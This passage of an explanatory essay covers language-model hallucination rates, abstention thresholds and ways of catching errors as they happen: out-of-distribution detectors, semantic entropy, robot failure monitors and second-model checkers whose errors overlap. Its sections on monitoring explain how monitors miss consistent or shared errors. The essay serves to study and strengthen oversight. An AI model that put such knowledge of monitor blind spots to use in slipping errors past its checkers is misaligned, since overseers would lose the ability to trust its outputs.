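This is the ratio that Zhou and colleagues used, apart from the partly correct answers. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, and it is easy to mistake for the share of wrong answers among all the answers the model gave. A hypothetical comparison shows how much the two can differ.

| | Small model | Large model |
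|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong | 15 | 12 |
| Declined | 45 | 8 |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 60% |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | 27% | 13% |

The large model gives fewer wrong answers, and its answers are half as likely to be wrong. Its hallucination rate is still more than twice as high, because the rate is calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly, and the large model has only 20 of those.

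The rate can rise as models get more questions right, even if their calibration and their confidence threshold for answering stay the same. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models face 100 questions and answer whenever their confidence is above 50%. The small model has 90% confidence on 20 questions and 10% on the other 80. It gets 18 right, gets two wrong and declines 80, so wrong answers make up 2% of the 82 questions it didn't answer correctly. The large model has 90% confidence on 80 questions and 10% on the other 20. It gets 72 right, gets eight wrong and declines 20, so its rate is 29% (eight of 28), although both models are wrong on one in ten of the questions they answer.

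### What the published scores show

The share of wrong answers behind each published rate can be calculated from the other scores. The first four models in the table below took the original test, while Claude Fable 5.2 took a version from which the firm had removed questions that most models could answer. The share of wrong answers in the last column excludes partly correct ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of answers given that are wrong |
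|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's, but the two models' answers were about equally likely to be wrong. GPT-5 gave more than twice as many wrong answers because it gave many more answers overall. Haiku would have been better for a user who can look elsewhere when a model declines to answer, and GPT-5 for one who needed as many right answers as possible and could check them.

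Rates among the newest models range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

The way the hallucination rate is calculated cannot fully explain the gap between Astra and Argon. Only Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than Astra, so Astra gets at most 79% right and at least 12% wrong. Argon's hallucination rate is 4%, so it gets at most 4% of all questions wrong. But Argon's caution also limits how many questions it gets right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists three settings of Fable 5.2 in the top three places on the main score, the lowest with 64 points. Argon scored no higher than that, so given its hallucination rate, it got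 at most about two-thirds of the questions right.

Some very small models also have among the lowest rates. In the current results, LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. In an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate at 1%. A model that small could reach such a rate by declining to answer almost every question, so a low rate alone is weak evidence that it can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

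### Comparisons within one developer's models

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.1 Opus come closest to a comparison of sizes within a family, since Anthropic sells Opus as its more capable line. Opus declined to answer less often than Haiku. It gave wrong answers to more of the questions, 31% against 22%, but it also gave more correct answers, and a larger share of its answers were correct. However, the two models belong to different generations, and Anthropic does not publish their sizes. In OpenAI's older SimpleQA results, declining to answer was associated with reasoning, not with size.

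Changes between releases have been much larger than these differences. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. If knowledge alone had changed, the rate should have stayed the same or gone up. Google's models changed even more, from roughly 85% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Argon a year later. The 85% is calculated from figures in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which reports that Gemini 3 Pro led the original test with a score of 13 and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. That works out at about 53% right and 40% wrong.

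The newer version of the test has harder questions, so Google's figures are not strictly comparable. But harder questions are unlikely to have cut the rate from 85% to 4%, and a larger or smaller parameter count is unlikely to have done so this quickly. The simplest explanation is that Google trained its newer models to decline to answer.

Reasoning effort may also matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort in the current results, compared with the 11% reported in October for high effort. If both figures come from the same version of the test, the model guesses almost three times as often at high effort as at medium effort, even though its size is the same.

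### How doubt turns into declining

A model declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, so it can guess too often either because its confidence is misleading or because its threshold is too low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested both parts of this process. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option. The models then got the same questions with a fifth option, to decline.

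The researchers fitted the chance of declining with the formula

P(decline) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and difficulty is based on how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs. The confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or decline is its threshold. Confidence from the first round predicted declining in the second far better than difficulty, the topic of the question or the availability of related information did.

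To test whether confidence causes the choice, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity. They averaged the activity on 25 questions where it was confident, subtracted the average on 25 where it was not, and added a small multiple of the difference to the activity on new questions. Gemma then declined fewer questions, and subtracting the difference instead made it decline more.

The experiment shows that this activity controls declining, but it is less clear what the activity represents. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline. The difference between the sets may therefore reflect some direct preference for declining as well as confidence in the answer. In a follow-up analysis, shifts in confidence accounted for most of the effect, but the researchers ran this analysis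 only on Gemma.

Changing the confidence threshold above which a model answers can greatly change its hallucination rate, even when its knowledge and calibration stay the same. Model Y has 90% confidence on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones. With a threshold of 20%, it answers every question and gets 40 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 100%. With a threshold of 50%, it answers only the easy questions, gets five wrong and declines the 50 hard ones, for a rate of 9%.

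Post-training or a line in the instructions can change how confident a model must be before it answers, without changing its size. In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to decline below a stated level of confidence, and the models used their confidence to apply that rule. The study also started with a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but they excluded it from the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions. Its parameter count falls between those of Gemma and the Qwen model, so size does not explain why it answered almost everything.

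### Questions with a false premise

AA-Omniscience questions all have answers, but the rules contain no answer for the audit-log ticket. Questions about things that do not exist are a closer test of that situation. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) put 110 such questions to Apple's on-device model for app developers, which has roughly 3 billion parameters. They compared it with three other small models and counted an error as confident if the model rated its confidence at least 80 out of 100.

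| Model | Confident answers to false-premise questions | AUROC of stated confidence on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, about 3 billion parameters | 69% | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 26% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13% | 0.52 |
| Ministral, 3 billion | 7% | 0.50 |

Models of nearly the same size ranged from 7% to 69%, so factors other than size can change the rate about tenfold. Training is the most likely factor, but Apple's model was also the only one that had to write its answers in a fixed structure.

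The Apple model refused to summarize 18% of harmless texts, while the other three refused none, so a general lack of caution does not explain its errors. It declined the wrong requests, which a single overall refusal rate would not have shown.

All four models' stated confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Apple's model gave an average confidence of 98.8% but was right less than a third of the time, which accounts for most of its 70-point calibration error. Other measures of a model's confidence may work better, however. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the probabilities their models assigned to answer options separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence the models put into words. Apple does not give developers access to its model's probabilities. Pandey and colleagues tested no large models, so they cannot say whether larger ones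 handle false premises better.

The effects of size, post-training and unfamiliarity are hard to separate because each study varies only some of them. Kadavath and colleagues varied size and the kind of task in models without post-training. Zhou and colleagues varied size and post-training, but used difficulty in place of unfamiliarity. Researchers could vary all three by testing several sizes of one model, before and after post-training, on familiar questions, unfamiliar ones and ones with false premises. If every question were multiple choice, with an option for "cannot be answered", researchers would no longer mistake gibberish from a model without post-training for caution.

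### When errors are equally common but not equally bad

A confident error can be a date that is off by a year or a court ruling that never happened. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, compared the severity of errors in 21 open models, using 10,000 factual questions. AI judges scored each response from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident invention. The study then borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

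log₁₀ N = a − b × m

N is the number of errors of severity m or worse. A low b means that N falls slowly as severity rises, so serious errors are relatively common. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but DeepSeek's b was 0.655 and Ministral's was 1.122. With each extra point of severity, the number of errors at least that severe fell to 22% of its previous value for DeepSeek and to 8% for Ministral. The formula applies only above a cutoff that the study set separately for each model, so these percentages do not give the total number of serious errors.

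Wang reports clear differences in b within 31 of 210 pairs of models with similar error rates, based on the AI judges' ratings, and within 85 pairs based on human ratings. The smaller figure is safer to rely on because people rated only 519 responses from 15 of the models, about 35 per model, which is very few for estimating how common rare errors are.

The paper also concludes that severe errors make up a greater share of larger models' errors. Among models that use all their parameters for every token, b fell as size rose, with a rank correlation of −0.56 on the judges' scores and −0.86 on the human scores. A correlation of −1 would mean that b fell with every increase in size. After Wang adjusted the judges' figures for differences in error rate, the correlation shrank to −0.20, which could easily be chance.

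The choice of cutoff matters even more. When Wang used the same cutoff of 0.5 for every model, which takes in all errors, the correlation reversed to +0.79. The formula for estimating b explains what this means:

b = 0.434 ÷ (average severity − cutoff + 0.25)

With a shared cutoff, a higher b can only come from a lower average severity. Larger models' errors were therefore milder on average, even if the frequency of their most severe errors fell more slowly as severity increased. Wang considers the two results compatible, with larger models making fewer small slips and relatively more serious inventions. But across the 21 models, b had a correlation of only 0.13 with the share of errors that were severe, so it is a poor guide to how many serious errors a user would encounter.

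A statement's severity score is also a poor measure of the harm done when an agent acts on that statement. On the audit-log ticket, the wrong team's name is a small factual error and came from a real document, but it leaves the customer waiting for an export that nobody is preparing.

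## Can such failures be caught as they happen?

On the audit-log ticket, the harm begins when the agent names a team, so a warning has to come before then. Because the correct answer isn't available at that point, a monitor can only look for signs of trouble in the model's own signals, disagreement between repeated attempts, or a second model's assessment.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input differs from familiar data and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Some detectors use the model's output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, and if these are low on average (high "perplexity"), the text is probably unlike its training text. Other detectors represent the model's internal activity on each input as a long list of numbers, called features, and measure how far a new input's list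 is from those of familiar inputs.

AUROC here is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. A second measure, FPR95, is the error rate at a single threshold. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (2022) sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measures the share of unfamiliar ones that also pass. Other researchers set it to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and measure the share of familiar ones wrongly flagged. In one test in the 2022 paper, a detector built on BERT, an early language model, had an AUROC of 92%, but 39% of unfamiliar requests passed as familiar.

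False alarms can also make a detector impractical. Suppose 20 of a help desk's 1,000 tickets are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 19 of them but also flags 20% of the other 980. Staff would get 215 alerts, and only 9% of them would be for unfamiliar tickets.

How well a detector works depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar text. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested detectors on a model with 160 million parameters. Perplexity separated Twitter posts from the training text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99%, but did no better than chance on a collection of reports (48%). The paper's own method had a higher average AUROC, 87% compared with 78%. But in separating posts on the forum 4chan from the training text, it misclassified 88% of one group when its threshold was set to classify 95% of the other correctly.

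It is unclear whether detection improves with size. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, but its main finding is that a simple detector, based on the angle between two lists of features, beat the others. A larger model may provide more informative features, but it has usually been trained on more kinds of text, so fewer inputs will stand out as unusual.

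A detector can also miss a familiar-looking input that needs a new response. After a concept shift, such as a new refund rule, a detector that checks only the customer's request must give it the same score as before. It would miss the audit-log ticket too, because nothing in the request shows that a rule is missing.

Detectors can also raise false alarms. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had two simulated robots close boxes whose sizes and proportions differed from those in training. The robots succeeded 41% of the time, but three detectors that compared the robots' observations with earlier successful runs raised an alarm on every success.

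### Measuring disagreement between answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, so it does not depend on whether the input looks strange. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps.

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with sampling turned on.
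2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer.
3. Add up the probability of each group, P(c), and measure the spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If the developer does not reveal the model's probabilities, the share of answers in each group can be used in place of P(c). Suppose an agent is asked ten times where to send a ticket that belongs with the billing team.

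| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing 10 times | 0 | No |
| Billing 4, security 3, data 3 | 1.09 | Yes |
| Security 10 times | 0 | No |

The measure catches the erratic agent. It gives the agent that always chooses security the same score as the one that is always right.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting wrong answers, compared with about 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Asking the model to judge whether its own answer was true worked less well but seemed to improve with model size. Some false alarms came from the step that groups answers by meaning. In one case, a model dated a television service's launch to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method counted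 these as different answers.

### Errors that every attempt repeats

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect errors a model makes consistently, and these may make up a larger share of errors as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Other errors became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

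Suppose a small model makes 30 erratic errors and 10 repeated ones, a large model makes 10 of each, and a monitor catches 80% of erratic errors and no repeated ones. The monitor catches 24 of the small model's 40 errors (60%) but only 8 of the large model's 20 (40%). The large model still makes fewer errors overall, and 10 repeated errors escape in both cases. Wrong answer keys could also explain part of the pattern.

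Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, since identical answers have no spread. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors. This second result is more informative because it suggests that self-consistent errors also resemble correct answers inside the model.

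Post-training can make a model's answers more uniform without changing its size. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions, or 79% with a different grouping method. On the affected questions, methods based on repeated sampling did no better than chance, while the model's uncertainty over individual tokens had an AUROC of 0.60. In a smaller test with longer answers, all the answers fell into one group for a third of the questions after post-training, compared with none before it.

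Very small models can have the opposite problem. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters that chose a wrong option, D, with almost no uncertainty over the token. Five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which varied enough to send the question to a larger model, and that model got it right. But if the small model had given D a probability above 99.9%, five samples under the same settings would almost certainly all have been D. The samples probably came from different settings, so the contrast between the low token uncertainty and the varied answers may be partly an artifact.

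*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found no steady trend with model size in how well a model's agreement with itself predicts correctness. Three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models answered each question from the multiple-choice science test GPQA 50 times. The correlation between a model's agreement with itself and whether its most common answer was correct was 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.35 for the middle one and 0.20 for the full one. When at least 80% of the full model's answers to a question agreed, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a small test of three Claude models, the middle one's agreement was also the most informative. The full GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the middle model on these questions, which is unusual, so the result may not apply where the larger model is clearly more accurate.

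Changing the question slightly can expose some false agreement. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the middle model's most common answer had the same content as before on only 35% of questions, and the full model's on 56%. Part of their apparent certainty came from a bias toward certain positions in the list. A help desk could run a similar check by listing the teams in a different order on each attempt.

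### Watching a robot's plans and its progress

A robot usually can't repeat an action to see whether it would do the same thing again. Agia and colleagues therefore look for inconsistency within a single run. Their robots plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and plan again, so each plan partly overlaps the one before. Their monitor, Sentinel, samples many possible plans at each point and measures the distance D between the overlapping parts of successive sets. It then adds up these distances:

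inconsistency so far = D₁ + D₂ + ... + Dₜ

A robot can reasonably pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but switching back and forth between the two increases the score. Sentinel raises an alarm when a run's total score exceeds those of 95% of earlier successful runs. This is guaranteed to limit false alarms only if new runs resemble the earlier ones, which they may not in an unfamiliar situation.

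A robot that stands still or puts an object in the wrong place can still have consistent plans. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, to judge whether the robot is making progress. The model receives a video of the run, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. In this role, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision but may be fast enough to detect a stall.

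In simulated tests where most failures were of this consistent kind, adding the second monitor raised the share of failures detected from 44% to 93% and the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. In tests with a real robot pushing a chair, the two monitors together detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The experiments varied the tasks and surroundings but not the size of the robot's model.

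Later work extends this kind of monitoring to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *SAFE* (2025) detects failures across many tasks, while *VLA-FAIL* (2026) is for models fine-tuned on particular tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) searches records of runs for signals of failure, and *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes a lightweight monitor. *ReAP* (2026) is designed to predict an action's risk before a failure becomes visible.

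### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model might catch an error that the first one always repeats, but only if it doesn't make the same error. Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. Error consistency, a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on, subtracts this expected overlap:

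error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

Overlap here is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. For two models that are each 80% accurate, the expected overlap is 68%. If the observed overlap is 84%, error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the overlap is no higher than expected from the models' accuracy.

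Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probabilities the models assign to the answers. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

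Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company.

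Both baselines treat all wrong options as equally tempting, which probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Capable models can rule out the implausible options and be left with the same plausible wrong answer. Two perfect models would also share every "error" caused by a faulty answer key. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports a further problem with multiple-choice tests. Across 24 models, the largest pattern in their errors beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and this pattern depended on a single small model.

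Some overlap in models' wrong answers remains after adjusting for their preferences for certain answer letters. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14 (71%), while their individual letter preferences predicted 38%. The more capable Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on six of the 12 questions both got wrong, so this small test did not show overlap rising with capability.

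Other recent results conflict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of the two best models on 62 tasks, while the weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90. Studies therefore often, but not always, find greater similarity among stronger models.

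### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and decide by majority. In the table, some questions mislead all three models, and their errors on the rest are independent.

| Questions that mislead all three | Majority is right | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 87% | 14% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |

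When 10% of questions mislead all three, the vote loses only three points of accuracy, but a unanimous answer is about nine times as likely to be wrong. Shared errors therefore harm voting most as a way to detect mistakes, because someone who checks only the split votes would miss them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

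effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. However, the "right" label was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may have been reasonable interpretations.

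Combining models cannot help with questions that all of them get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models put the joint failure rate at only about 2%, so checking models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together. But 17 problems is a small number, and faulty reference answers or grading could account for some of them.

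### A different checker or a more accurate one?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both models are wrong on 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving both error rates instead, while keeping the correlation at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%.

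Their experiments with 15 models, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, fit this arithmetic. With classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared errors did not fall.

The formula also shows that if larger models make fewer but more similar errors, a second model can catch a smaller share of those errors and still leave fewer undetected. For example, two small models might have error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.2, and two large ones error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.4. The small models err together on 7.2% of false claims, so each misses 36% of the other's errors. The large models err together on only 4.6%, but each misses 46% of the other's errors.

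Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking models about opposite claims. A model that accepts both "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. This check misses models that accept only the false claim.

### Errors can vary within a model and overlap between models

A model's answers can vary between attempts even when its errors are correlated with another model's. Suppose two models always get the same half of the questions right. On each remaining question, there is one wrong answer that each model gives 60% of the time, and each gives the right answer 40% of the time. Each model often changes its answer to these questions when asked again. Both models are wrong on 18% of all questions, twice the 9% expected if two models with 70% accuracy made independent errors,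 and when both are wrong they always give the same answer. Semantic entropy would flag these questions because each model's answers vary, but comparing a single answer from each model would often miss the error because the two wrong answers would match.

One model can also repeat an error that another does not make. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues report, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues' questions also had no fixed options, so the models could be wrong in more ways.

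The second model's internal activity helped to detect these errors. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, adding signals from Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88. Using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters instead raised it to 0.85, so the second model can help even when it is smaller than the model it checks.

A second model may not catch the mistake on the audit-log ticket if it reads the same documents and follows the same retired note. A better check would require the agent to cite a rule before it assigns the ticket, and would use ordinary software to confirm that the rule is still in force. If there is no such rule, the ticket would go to a person, however confident or consistent the agent is.
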